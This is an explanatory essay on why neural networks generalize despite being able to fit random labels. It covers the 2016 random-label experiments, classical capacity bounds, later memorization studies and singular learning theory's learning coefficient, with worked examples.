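# Random labels, natural data and the learning coefficient: what singular learning theory says about generalization

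## What did the random-label experiments show?

A trained model generalizes when it predicts well on examples that were not in its training data. Neural networks generalize well on photographs, speech and text, but researchers still don't agree on why, partly because the same networks can fit labels that carry no information. In a random-label experiment, researchers replace every label in a data set with one drawn at random and train the network as usual. The network gets a perfect or nearly perfect training score, even though the data contain no rule to learn. Singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian learning for models in which different parameters can give the same predictions, offers an explanation based on the learning coefficient, a quantity whose value depends on the distribution behind the data.

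### Errors, losses and Bayesian terms

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a label. A neural network classifier has adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, which training changes step by step to fit labelled examples. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), computes how changing each weight would affect the fit on a small batch of examples, then adjusts all the weights slightly to improve that fit. The training error is the fraction of training examples the network gets wrong. The test error is the same fraction on fresh examples from the same source, and the generalization gap is the difference between the two. An overparameterized network has more parameters than training examples. Classical statistical intuition is that such a network will overfit, meaning it will have a low training error but a high test error.

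Most classifiers return a probability for each label, and training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A network that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30 nats, whatever the label. If the labels are uniformly random, no predictor can do better than that on average on new examples. A confident predictor that gives one class 0.99 and splits the remaining 0.01 evenly among the other nine has a much higher average loss, about 6.1 nats, even though both predictors have an error rate of 90%.

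The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence isolates the avoidable part of the loss. For a true distribution q and a prediction p over labels y it is

D(q‖p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y)/p(y)],

which is zero when p equals q and positive otherwise. The average cross-entropy on new examples equals the entropy of q, which nobody can remove, plus this divergence. In the example above the confident predictor pays 2.3 nats of entropy and 3.8 nats of divergence.

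A Bayesian learner keeps a probability distribution over all settings of the weights instead of choosing one. It starts with a prior distribution and multiplies each setting's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability that the setting gives to the observed labels. Dividing these products by their sum gives the posterior distribution. The sum is the marginal likelihood, which is the probability of the observed labels averaged over the prior. Suppose there are two settings, each with a prior probability of 0.5, and two possible labels. The first setting gives each label a probability of 0.5 on every input, and the second gives 0.9 to whichever label is observed. After three examples, the likelihoods are 0.125 and 0.729, so the marginal likelihood is 0.427 and the second setting has a posterior probability of 0.85.

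### The experiments of 2016

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the puzzle famous in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016, updated 2021). They trained each of several standard image classifiers on the original data and, separately, on a copy with randomized labels. The data came from CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-10 they tried two kinds of convolutional network, which slide the same small filters across the whole image, and two multilayer perceptrons, which have no built-in knowledge of which pixels are neighbours. These networks had between 1.2 and 1.7 million parameters, or about 24 to 35 per training image.

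There were six data conditions:

- the true labels;
- partly corrupted labels, where each label has a probability p of being swapped for a random class;
- wholly random labels;
- shuffled pixels, with one fixed permutation for all images;
- random pixels, with a different permutation for each image;
- Gaussian noise in place of the images, with matching mean and variance.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with and without regularization, which is any technique that discourages complicated fits. They used data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images, such as crops), weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and, on ImageNet, dropout (switching off random units during training). The accuracies below are in percent. The first column of numbers shows results with all the regularizers they tried for that network.

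| Network and data | True labels, regularized: test | True labels, unregularized: train / test | Random labels, unregularized: train / test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | 89.05 | 100.0 / 85.75 | 100.0 / 9.78 |
| Small Inception without batch normalization, CIFAR-10 | 83.00 | 100.0 / 82.00 | 100.0 / 10.12 |
| Small Alexnet, CIFAR-10 | 81.22 | 100.0 / 76.07 | 99.82 / 9.86 |
| Perceptron, three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 53.35 | 100.0 / 52.39 | 100.0 / 10.48 |
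| Perceptron, one hidden layer, CIFAR-10 | 50.39 | 100.0 / 50.51 | 99.34 / 10.61 |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | 77.84 | 99.53 / 59.80 | 95.20 / 0.11 |

The last column shows that training accuracy is, surprisingly, perfect or close to it, even for more than a million random labels spread over a thousand classes. Nobody had retuned the training settings for random labels. Test accuracy is at chance, as it has to be, which is 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

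Regularization matters less than one might hope. Networks trained without it lose some test accuracy on true labels (18 points on ImageNet) but still generalize far better than chance. Regularized networks can usually still memorize random labels. Inception V3 reached 91.18% training accuracy on random ImageNet labels with both dropout and weight decay, but Alexnet with weight decay failed to converge on random labels.

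When some of the labels were corrupted, the networks fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption, while test error rose steadily towards 90% as more labels were corrupted. A network can therefore learn the remaining signal and also fit the noise. Zhang and colleagues report training curves for the altered images, and the networks fitted these perfectly too. They began to converge sooner on random pixels and Gaussian noise than on real photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images lie further apart than photographs of the same kind of object, which makes it easier to give them arbitrary labels. The shuffled-pixel condition differs because a fixed permutation destroys no information and leaves a rule to be found, and for a perceptron the task is practically the same as the original.

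Training took longer on random labels than on true labels, but only by a small constant factor, according to Zhang and colleagues. A later LessWrong essay on the experiments, *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, puts that factor at 1.5 to 3.5.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any desired outputs on n inputs of dimension d, so the ability to fit random labels isn't peculiar to the networks they tested. The proof projects the inputs onto a line, where they fall in some order, and places one hinge (a unit that stays at zero up to a threshold and then rises) just before each of them. The first input activates only the first hinge, the second activates the first two, and so on. One can therefore set the output weights in order, each correcting the output for the next input without changing the earlier ones. For CIFAR-10, cropped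 as in the experiments, this takes 102,352 weights, and the networks in the table have more than ten times as many.

### The argument against measures that ignore the labels

Classical statistical learning theory relates the generalization gap to the capacity of a model class, which here means how many different labelings the class can fit.

The best-known capacity measure for problems with two labels is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labeling them, some member of the class gets all the labels right. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Straight lines in the plane shatter three points that form a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is three. The number of parameters is no substitute for the VC dimension. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and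 Romeijn, 2026) gives the example of the sine curves sin(αx), which have a single parameter and an infinite VC dimension.

Rademacher complexity measures the same flexibility on average, on the inputs at hand. Attach a random label σ_i of +1 or −1 to each of n inputs x_i, find the member h of the class H that agrees best with them, and average over the random draws:

R(H) = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σ_i h(x_i) ].

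(Strictly it is a supremum, since the class may have no best member.) A class that can fit every random labeling scores 1. The standard theorem says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + R(H) + 3 √( ln(2/δ) / 2n ).

With 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the last term is about 0.02, so the bound depends almost entirely on R(H). Training on random labels measures R(H) almost directly, so Zhang and colleagues expect it to be close to 1 for their networks on comparable two-label problems. The theorem then gives an upper bound of about 1 on the error rate, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 1.

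The trouble goes beyond these two measures. Take the small Inception network without regularization.

1. Hold fixed the architecture, the training procedure, the number of examples and the images. Change only the labels.
2. On true labels the generalization gap is 14 percentage points. On random labels it is 90.
3. A measure computed from the fixed ingredients has the same value in both cases, and so does any bound on the gap that rests on it.
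4. If the bound is valid for random labels, it must allow a gap of 90 points. Applied to the true labels, it therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 90%, which is what blind guessing achieves.

These measures fail because they do not depend on the labels. Researchers usually summarize this by saying that data-independent measures fail, but Rademacher complexity in the form above does depend on the data, through the images, and still fails. Uniform stability fails in the same way. It measures how much replacing one training example can change the outcome of a learning algorithm in the worst case, and the worst case is the same for both sets of labels.

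In the random-label experiments, SGD reached solutions that memorize the training data. This rules out the argument that a network's nominal capacity is irrelevant because SGD reaches only a small, well-behaved part of what the architecture could represent. *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues, 2017) makes the idea behind that argument precise by defining a training procedure's effective capacity as the set of functions it reaches on at least one data set, and this set includes the memorizing solutions.

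The experiments ruled out the explanation that networks generalize *because* their model class is simple, but they did not refute any theorem. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the classical theorems give a guarantee that holds for every possible data distribution, which only classes of limited capacity can have. A rich class may still do well on the particular distributions that suit it.

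A measure that depends on the labels can also be a poor guide to generalization. Zhang and colleagues measured the norm, or size, of the weights in a linear method that fits the handwritten digits of the MNIST data set exactly. Better preprocessing of the images halved the test error, from 1.2% to 0.6%, while the norm rose from about 220 to 390. The solution with the higher norm predicted better, even though a low norm was supposed to indicate a simple solution.

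### How training differs on real and random labels

Within months of the 2016 result, Arpit and colleagues tested whether networks memorize everything, including photographs with true labels. In one experiment, they trained a perceptron for a single pass through the data from 100 random starting points and recorded which examples it got right. With real data, it got some examples right nearly every time and others almost never. When noise replaced the images, the examples differed about as much as they would by chance. Real data therefore contain some easy examples, presumably because a simple pattern covers them.

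They also mixed random labels into real data and followed the network through training. Accuracy on held-out examples peaked before the network had fitted the training set, then fell as the network fitted the wrong labels. During the decline, a tiny change to the pixels flipped the prediction for more and more inputs, a sign that the boundaries between classes were becoming more crowded. So the networks fitted simple patterns first and the noise later. Dropout could hold back the fitting of random labels with little or no loss of accuracy on real data, which qualifies the earlier verdict on regularization. Arpit and colleagues concluded that capacity has to be understood relative to the data, and they left developing such a measure as a research goal. However, they defined memorization as whatever networks do on noise, so their finding that networks do something else on real data leaves open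 how much networks also memorize real data in the everyday sense.

A network trained on random labels still learns something about the structure of the images. In *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels and then on 25,000 different images. The second round of training often went faster than training from scratch, whether the new labels were real or random, even after they had rescaled the weights to their original size. They traced much of the effect to the first layer. For inputs with a Gaussian distribution, they proved that training on random labels aligns that layer's weights with the principal components of the data, the directions in which the inputs vary most and least. In a small network, drawing fresh first-layer weights from the aligned distribution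 reproduced nearly the whole speedup. In other settings, the pretraining slowed the second round because units in the later layers had specialized and stopped responding to new images. In the example they describe in detail, final test accuracy on real labels was lower after the pretraining, whether it had sped training up or slowed it down.

*Neural Network Memorization Dissection* (2019) concluded that two networks that memorize the same labels do not end up as the same classifier, with the slogan that networks have "one way to learn and N ways to memorize". The survey *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) describes a related finding, that the deep layers of generalizing networks resemble each other more than those of memorizing networks do. The most direct evidence is from *Memorization in image classification* (October 2026), in which Attri and Guth trained 20 convolutional networks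 on CIFAR-10 in each of three conditions (true labels, random labels, random pixels), varying only the random starting weights. With true labels, the 20 networks made similar predictions on training and test images. With random labels, their predictions on the training images first diverged and then became practically identical, as they must once every network has fitted the same labels. On new images, each of these networks grew more confident as training went on, and they increasingly disagreed with each other.

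Attri and Guth report that the predicted label for any one new image is uniformly distributed over the ten classes as the starting weights vary. Averaging the predictions of many memorizing networks should therefore give something close to the uniform predictor, even though each network is confidently wrong nine times in ten. Measured in nats, the average would be much better than a single network, which matters for any theory that averages over a posterior. The networks trained on randomly labelled photographs disagreed somewhat less than 20 independent guessers would, while those trained on random pixels came very close to that benchmark. The lower disagreement among the photograph networks may come from some shared influence of the images, uneven confidence, or both, since the benchmark assumes that all the networks are equally confident.

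Attri and Guth also found that a network needed to see each example fewer times to fit random labels as the data set grew from 3,125 to 50,000 images. If the network stored each label separately, that number should not depend on how many other examples there are. With the batch size held constant, their fitted curves give about 59 presentations of each example at 3,125 images and 36 at 50,000 for random labels, against 34 and 12 for true labels. At 50,000 images, random labels therefore took three times as many presentations as true labels, which is within the range quoted for the 2016 experiments. Part of the drop occurs because a pass through a larger data set contains more weight updates. By the same curves, fitting sixteen times as many randomly labeled examples still takes roughly ten times as many updates. Arpit and colleagues had reported the opposite trend on noise, with more data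 requiring more passes. The two studies used different networks and stopping points, and Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once, so the conflict is unresolved.

### Random labels as a training signal

More recent work uses random labels to measure memorization during ordinary training. In *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, Becker and Risse (2024) gave every training image a random label alongside its real one. The network learned the real labels as usual, while small additional output layers, which had no influence on the rest of the network, were trained to predict the random labels from its internal features. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark with 100 classes, these layers predicted the random labels almost perfectly. A network trained only on true labels had evidently kept enough detail to tell its individual training images apart. Becker and Risse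 then added a penalty that pushed the network to discard this detail. The penalty reduced memorization but did not improve test accuracy, which they took as evidence against the classical prediction.

Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) got more mixed results in the follow-up, *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*. They applied a similar penalty to a vision transformer, an image classifier without convolutional layers, on ImageNet. Test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%, and the generalization gap narrowed. On CIFAR-100, the same penalty lowered test accuracy without changing training accuracy. This happened with both a convolutional network and a transformer, which suggests that the data caused the difference. They propose that memorizing individual examples helps when a data set has too few examples of each kind, because the features those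 few share may be accidents of sampling. As the proposal implies, the benefit of the penalty disappeared when they trained on smaller portions of ImageNet. They also found that the benefit grew when they added wrong labels to the training data.

It is debatable how far these results test the classical theory. The Rademacher theorem gives an upper bound on the error, and the error need not fall when the bound does. Rademacher complexity is also a property of a whole class of models, whereas the accuracy of a random-label head describes a single layer of one trained network. Measuring only one layer can be misleading. With the penalty on the last of the transformer's twelve layers, memorization collapsed there but rose in layers two to six. When Becker and colleagues penalized all twelve layers at once, memorization fell throughout the network and the gain in test accuracy disappeared.

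## What is the learning coefficient, and why does it depend on the data?

The learning coefficient roughly measures how much of a model's parameter space predicts almost as well as the best parameters. Sumio Watanabe, who founded singular learning theory, introduced it in 2001. Its definition includes the distribution that generates the data, so it can change when only the labels change.

### The truth, the model and the prior

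The definition needs three ingredients, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call the model-truth-prior triplet:

- the true distribution q(x, y), from which nature draws inputs x and labels y;
- the model p(y|x, w), which is the probability that a network with parameters w gives to label y on input x;
- the prior φ(w) over the parameters.

The function K(w) is the KL divergence from the truth to the model, averaged over inputs:

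K(w) = E_x [ D( q(·|x) ‖ p(·|x, w) ) ].

K is the avoidable part of the loss on new examples, so it can be large even when the training loss is zero. For the confident predictor described earlier, K is 3.8 nats.

If K(w) = 0 for some parameter w, the model contains the true distribution, which statisticians then call realizable. Otherwise K has a positive minimum K₀, and the theory uses the excess K(w) − K₀.

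In a regular model, different parameters always give different predictions, and K is shaped like a bowl around a single best point. Neural networks are singular. For example, doubling the weights going into a hinge unit and halving the weights coming out of it doesn't change any prediction. The optimal parameters of a singular model usually form curves and surfaces that cross in places.

### How to read off λ and m

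Let V(ε) be the prior probability of all parameters whose excess divergence is below ε. As ε goes to zero, V(ε) always ends up following the law

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is a positive rational number and m is a positive whole number. The exponent λ is the learning coefficient and m is its multiplicity. A small λ means that the set of nearly optimal parameters shrinks slowly as the tolerance tightens.

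Four small examples show how this works. Each parameter has a uniform prior between −1 and 1.

| K | V(0.01) | V(0.0001) | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 10% | 1% | 1/2 | 1 |
| w⁴ | 32% | 10% | 1/4 | 1 |
| a² + b² | 0.79% | 0.0079% | 1 | 1 |
| (ab)² | 33% | 5.6% | 1/2 | 2 |

For K = w², the condition K < ε means that |w| < √ε. The prior probability of this interval is proportional to ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. For K = w⁴, the interval is |w| < ε^(1/4), which is much wider because K is flatter near its minimum. For K = a² + b², the parameters with K < ε fill a disc of radius √ε, whose area is proportional to ε.

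The last example is singular. K = (ab)² vanishes on both axes, so the good parameters form a thin cross whose arms widen towards the centre. The exact probability that |ab| < √ε is √ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)). For small ε the logarithmic part dominates, so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The learning coefficient is half that of the bowl a² + b², which also has two parameters.

Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, gives a shortcut in the AXRP interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If K looks locally like a sum of squares of D independent coordinates, the learning coefficient there is D/2. The number of other parameters doesn't matter, because they can vary locally without changing K.

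Harder cases need a change of coordinates that turns K into a product of powers. For the bowl, polar coordinates do this by turning a² + b² into r² and the area element into r dr dθ. In general, if K behaves like a product of factors u_j^(2k_j) in the new coordinates, and the volume element like a product of factors |u_j|^(h_j), then each coordinate with k_j > 0 gives a candidate value for λ, (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The smallest candidate is λ, and m is the number of coordinates that tie for it. In the bowl, r has h = 1 and 2k = 2, so λ = 1. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities guarantees that suitable coordinates exist, although they may have to be defined on several overlapping patches.

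Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, computes λ for a neural network with three parameters and K = (ab + c)² + a²b⁴. In one of four patches, he keeps a and b and sets c = ab(bv − 1), where v is a new coordinate. Then ab + c = ab²v, so K = a²b⁴(v² + 1), and the volume element gains a factor |ab²|. The candidates for λ are (1 + 1)/2 = 1 from a and (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4 from b. No other patch has a smaller candidate, so λ = 3/4 and m = 1. A regular model with three parameters would have λ = 3/2.

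The local learning coefficient (LLC) applies the same definition near a single parameter w*, which must be a local minimum of the loss. It is the exponent we get by counting only the good parameters in a small ball around w*. The global λ is the smallest LLC among the global minima. Lau and colleagues introduced the LLC so that researchers could study one trained network at a time, by estimating its LLC from samples of nearby weights.

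Furman and Lau (2024), in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*, interpret λ in bits. When m = 1, halving an already small tolerance ε multiplies V(ε) by 2^(−λ), so it takes λ more bits to pick out the parameters that meet the stricter tolerance.

### What λ says about Bayesian learning

Watanabe's first result concerns the free energy F, which is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood. For n training examples,

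F = n L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + R_n,

where w₀ is an optimal parameter, L_n(w₀) is its average loss on the training examples, and R_n is a random term that stays bounded in probability as n grows. A lower free energy means that the model gave the data a higher probability.

The shape of the formula follows from the definition of λ. If the model contains the true distribution, the log-likelihood of a parameter w over n examples is about n K(w) nats lower than that of the best parameter. When K(w) is well below 1/n, this difference is less than one nat, so the data are only weak evidence against w. The marginal likelihood is therefore roughly the likelihood of the best parameter multiplied by V(1/n), the prior probability of the parameters with K(w) < 1/n. V(1/n) is proportional to n^(−λ) (log n)^(m−1), and minus its logarithm gives the λ and m terms.

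The second result concerns the Bayes generalization error G(n), which is the expected KL divergence from the truth to the posterior-averaged prediction after n examples. Since the free energy adds up the losses from predicting the examples one after another, G(n) is the expected increase in free energy, beyond the entropy of the truth, when one more example arrives. The increase in λ log n is about λ/n. Aoyagi (2010), in *Log canonical threshold and singularities in learning theory*, gives the law as

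G(n) ≈ λ/n − (m − 1)/(n log n),

for models that contain the truth, provided that the error has an expansion of this kind at all. If the model does not contain the truth, the best achievable divergence K₀ remains however many examples arrive.

We can check the first term, λ/n, on data from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean. Here K is half the squared error in the mean, so λ = 1/2. With a flat prior, the exact Bayes generalization error is ½ log(1 + 1/n). At n = 100 this is 0.004975 nats, close to the 0.005 given by λ/n.

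The free energy theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from q, that the parameter space is bounded, and that the log-probabilities depend analytically on the parameters, which means that a power series describes them near every point. Hinge units have a corner where no power series works, so the theorem as Watanabe wrote it does not cover networks built from them. Lau and colleagues point out that these conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that one can relax most of them case by case.

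The remaining condition, relatively finite variance, is harder to check. It requires that all optimal parameters make the same predictions, and that the log-likelihood ratio between the best parameter and any other has a mean square no larger than a constant times its mean. This holds automatically when the model can represent the true distribution exactly. Lau and colleagues say it is unclear how reasonable the condition is for real data.

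Both results are also about a Bayesian learner that averages over its posterior. SGD returns a single network, and no theorem shows that the λ/n law holds in that case.

Lau and colleagues apply the free energy formula to separate regions of parameter space, each with its own minimum loss and its own LLC. The posterior concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy, which need not be the one that fits best. Suppose region A's loss is 0.01 nats per example higher than region B's, but its LLC is 50 lower. At n = 10,000, the worse fit adds 100 nats to A's free energy relative to B's, and the lower LLC subtracts 50 × ln 10,000 ≈ 460, so the posterior concentrates on A. At n = 100,000 the figures are 1,000 and 576, so it concentrates on B. The switch comes at about 55,000 examples. Murfet describes such jumps, from simpler to more accurate solutions as data accumulate, as the main difference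 between Bayesian learning in singular and regular models. He adds that the theory leaves out lower-order terms, so only experiments can show whether the jumps occur in a given system.

### Why the true distribution enters

In a regular model with d parameters, K is bowl-shaped around its minimum and behaves like a sum of d independent squares, so λ = d/2 and m = 1. The true distribution determines where the minimum lies and how steeply K rises around it, but neither affects the exponent λ. The free energy formula then reduces to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for comparing models, whose penalty is (d/2) log n whatever the data are. For this reason, *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory* (Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani, 2026) describes the learning coefficient as half the effective number of parameters.

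In a singular model, the true distribution matters more because it determines both where K is zero and how flat K is around those points. For example, the smallest possible linear network has one input, one hidden unit and one output, and it predicts y = bax plus normal noise. If the true slope is s and the inputs have variance 1, then K = ½(ab − s)².

When s is 2, K vanishes on the curve ab = 2, which has two smooth branches. Near any point of the curve, K is the square of a single coordinate that measures distance from the curve, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. When s is 0, the two branches merge into the crossing axes of the earlier example, and m becomes 2. The network and the prior are the same in both cases. Only the multiplicity changes in this small network, but in larger ones λ changes too.

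Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, centred his reply to the critical post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* on this dependence. The post claimed that the theory ignores the prior and the way parameters map to functions. Forré answered that λ depends on the sampling distribution, the prior, and the map from parameters to distributions. He compared the λ/n law to what VC dimension offers for two-label classification, except that λ depends on all three and describes the average case instead of the worst. He also conceded that people usually train networks with SGD instead of Bayesian methods and often care about other kinds of generalization error.

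Of the three ingredients, usually only the architecture and the truth affect λ. If the prior is smooth and positive at the optimal parameters, its exact shape affects only the constant c. The prior changes λ when it vanishes there. For example, with K = w² and a prior proportional to |w|, V(ε) is proportional to ε and λ rises from 1/2 to 1.

This makes λ hard to use in practice, because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs or text. *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (2013) describes the circular problem with a simple example. A statistician who wants to find the rank of a linear relationship needs λ to score the candidate ranks, but λ depends on the true rank. In his 2012 paper, Watanabe tried to avoid this problem by estimating the free energy from the data alone.

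### A two-layer linear network, worked in full

Exact values of λ are rare. Furman and Lau note that nobody has calculated one for a deep nonlinear network. The best-understood neural network is the two-layer linear one, which statisticians call reduced-rank regression. It has M inputs, H hidden units and N outputs, and predicts

y = BAx + noise,

where A is the H × M matrix of weights into the hidden units, B is the N × H matrix of weights out of them, and the noise is normal with variance 1 in each output. The true map is another matrix C of rank r, where the rank is the number of independent directions in which the outputs respond to the inputs. If r is at most H, the model contains the truth.

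The error in the map is S = BA − C, and z is the noise in one example. *Real Log Canonical Thresholds at Non-singular Points* (2024) gives the log-likelihood ratio between truth and model on that example as ½‖Sx‖² − zᵀSx. K is the average of this ratio, and the noise averages to zero, so K = ½ E‖Sx‖². If the inputs vary in every direction, K behaves like ‖BA − C‖², the sum of the squared errors in the entries of BA.

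Aoyagi and Watanabe solved this model for every combination of sizes in 2005, and Aoyagi restates the theorem in the 2010 paper. The main case applies when N + r ≤ M + H, M + r ≤ N + H and H + r ≤ M + N. Then

λ = [ 2(H + r)(M + N) − (M − N)² − (H + r)² ] / 8

with m = 1 if M + N + H + r is even. If that sum is odd, one adds 1/8 to λ, and m = 2.

A network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10 hidden units has 2,000 parameters, so d/2 = 1,000. The formula becomes [400(10 + r) − (10 + r)²]/8, plus 1/8 when r is odd. The last two columns below use n = 10,000 and are in nats.

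| Rank of the true map | λ | m | λ log n | λ/n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 487.5 | 1 | 4,490 | 0.049 |
| 1 | 535 | 2 | 4,928 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 722 | 2 | 6,650 | 0.072 |
| 10 | 950 | 1 | 8,750 | 0.095 |
| Regular model with 2,000 parameters | 1,000 | 1 | 9,210 | 0.100 |

The first four rows use the same architecture, but λ and the predicted error almost double from rank 0 to rank 10. The correction for m = 2 is about 0.00001 nats, which is too small to show in the table.

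Counting the squared terms in K explains the two extremes. When the true map has rank 10, every hidden unit is in use. The only way to change the weights without changing the map is to mix the hidden units by an invertible 10 × 10 matrix and undo the mixing in the next layer, which accounts for 100 directions. K rises in the other 1,900, so the learning coefficient is half of 1,900, or 950.

When the rank is 0, the network must have BA = 0. One way to do this is to set all of A to zero and leave B free. K then rises in the 1,000 directions of A, and the coefficient is half of that, 500. A mixed arrangement gives a slightly lower coefficient. Five hidden units have zero output weights, so nothing downstream uses them, and the other five have zero input weights, so they never respond. Disturbing either set of zeros raises K, which gives 500 + 500 directions. But disturbances of the two sets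 can cancel in the product BA, which removes 5 × 5 = 25 directions. The remaining 975 give a coefficient of 487.5, as in the theorem.

A map of rank 0 sends every input to zero, so the outputs are pure noise, unrelated to the inputs. The network's learning coefficient is lowest when this is the true map. Even then, at n = 10,000, the Bayesian learner's loss is about 0.049 nats per prediction higher than if it had known there was no relationship, because its prior allows for one.

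The coefficient depends on the rank of the true map but not on its magnitude. A rank-10 map with one extremely weak direction has λ = 950, like any other rank-10 map. With a modest amount of data, though, the learner cannot distinguish it from a rank-9 map, for which λ = 905. The limiting value of 950 may therefore describe the learner only at much larger sample sizes.

*Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) used a smaller version of the model, with six inputs, six outputs, a true rank of 3 and 500 examples. Networks with one or two hidden units cannot express a rank-3 map, so the λ/n law does not apply to them. For three, four, five and six hidden units, the formula gives λ = 13.5, 15, 16 and 17, while d/2 rises from 18 to 36. Doubling the number of parameters raises the predicted error by only about a quarter.

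### Width, depth and the inputs

Even in a singular model, λ need not depend on the truth. If the network is wide enough that H + r > M + N, the theorem gives λ = MN/2. The values for 100 inputs and 100 outputs are as follows.

| Hidden units | d/2 | λ at rank 0 | λ at rank 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 487.5 | 950 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 3,750 | 3,987.5 |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

The widest network has 200,000 parameters, but a linear map from 100 inputs to 100 outputs has only 10,000 entries, and λ never exceeds half that number. So λ stays moderate even when the parameter count is very large, which is necessary for a theory of overparameterized networks. At this width, however, λ is the same for every true map, including the map that sends everything to zero, so we cannot assume that the learning coefficient always separates real structure from noise.

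In 2024, Aoyagi extended the theorem to linear networks with any number of layers. Lau and colleagues evaluated the extended formula for randomly drawn networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers and found that λ fell as depth increased, even though deeper networks have more parameters.

Two data sets with equally random labels can have different learning coefficients, because the coefficient also depends on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose the 100 inputs of the original network, with its 10 hidden units, always lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, as they would if half of them were copies of the other half. Half of the weights in A then have no effect on K, and the network behaves as if it had 50 inputs. The theorem's case for such unequal layer sizes gives λ = 250 at rank 0 and 700 at rank 10, down from 487.5 and 950.

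Suzuki and colleagues give a recent example with two-valued labels, from the statistics of testing. In their model, the probability that person i gives a positive answer to question j is a logistic function of a_j(θ_i − b_j), where θ_i is the person's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty and a_j is its discrimination, or how strongly the answer depends on ability. One observation is a complete table of answers, and n counts independent repetitions of the whole table, although real tests are not repeated this way. With 20 questions and 100 people, there are 139 parameters after fixing one person's ability at zero. If every discrimination is nonzero and the abilities differ, the only redundancy is the common scale of ability, so K behaves locally like a sum of 138 squares and λ = 69. If every answer is a fair coin flip, setting all 20 discriminations to zero reproduces the truth exactly,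 whatever the values of the other 119 parameters, so λ is at most 10.

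## What does the theory predict when the labels are random?

Singular learning theory starts from a true distribution, and "random labels" can describe at least three of them. An input may get a new random label each time it appears, or it may have one random label that never changes. We may also treat the randomly labelled training set as the whole distribution. The learning coefficient is low in the first case and can be high in the other two, and much confusion comes from mixing these cases up.

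### Fresh labels, independent of the inputs

Zhang and colleagues drew each random label independently of the image. A new image would get its label the same way, so the true distribution gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 for every image. A neural network can represent this uniform predictor in a huge number of ways.

Suppose 512 units feed the output layer of a ten-class network. If all the output weights are zero, the network predicts uniformly whatever the weights in the earlier layers are. The output layer has 10 × 513 = 5,130 parameters, including the biases. Adding the same amount to all ten outputs doesn't change the predicted probabilities, so only 9 × 513 = 4,617 directions can raise K. The learning coefficient is therefore at most 4,617/2, or about 2,309, even if the earlier layers contain many millions of weights. At n = 50,000, the λ/n law gives an excess loss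 of at most 0.046 nats.

A Bayesian learner that follows this law has a loss of about 2.35 nats on new examples, compared with 6.1 for the confident predictor described earlier, though both are right 10% of the time. By the theory's standard the Bayesian learner has generalized well, because it has learned that the images carry no information about the labels. The linear network whose true map has rank 0 is another case where the inputs carry no information about the outputs.

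How the labels are randomized matters. Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, trained a perceptron on MNIST after replacing every label with a randomly chosen wrong class. These labels still depend on the image because they are never the true class. The best possible loss is therefore ln 9, about 2.20 nats, instead of the 2.30 for uniformly random labels. Accuracy on the true classes of test images fell to 0.5%, far below chance, but the predictions still carried information about the true class, evidently because the perceptron had learned which class to avoid.

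### A fixed table of labels

Now suppose there are only finitely many possible inputs, each with a random label that never changes. The labels are then a fixed function of the inputs, and because the same inputs keep coming back, memorizing that function is the right way to predict them.

A small model shows how much this changes λ. It predicts one of two labels for each of 1,000 inputs, and the log-odds of the first label for input i are a·b_i. Its 1,001 parameters are one shared a and a separate b_i for each input.

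- If every label is a fresh coin flip, setting a = 0 reproduces the truth exactly, whatever the values of the b_i. Only one direction raises K, so λ = 1/2.
- If each input has its own randomly chosen favourite label, which it gets 88% of the time, every product a·b_i must equal +2 or −2. K rises in 1,000 independent directions, so λ = 500.

Both cases use the same inputs and architecture. In a list of a thousand examples where each input appears once, the two kinds of label look equally random. They differ when an input is repeated.

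The example gives each input a favourite label instead of a certain one because a network with bounded weights cannot represent a table without noise. Such a network never gives any label a probability of exactly 1.

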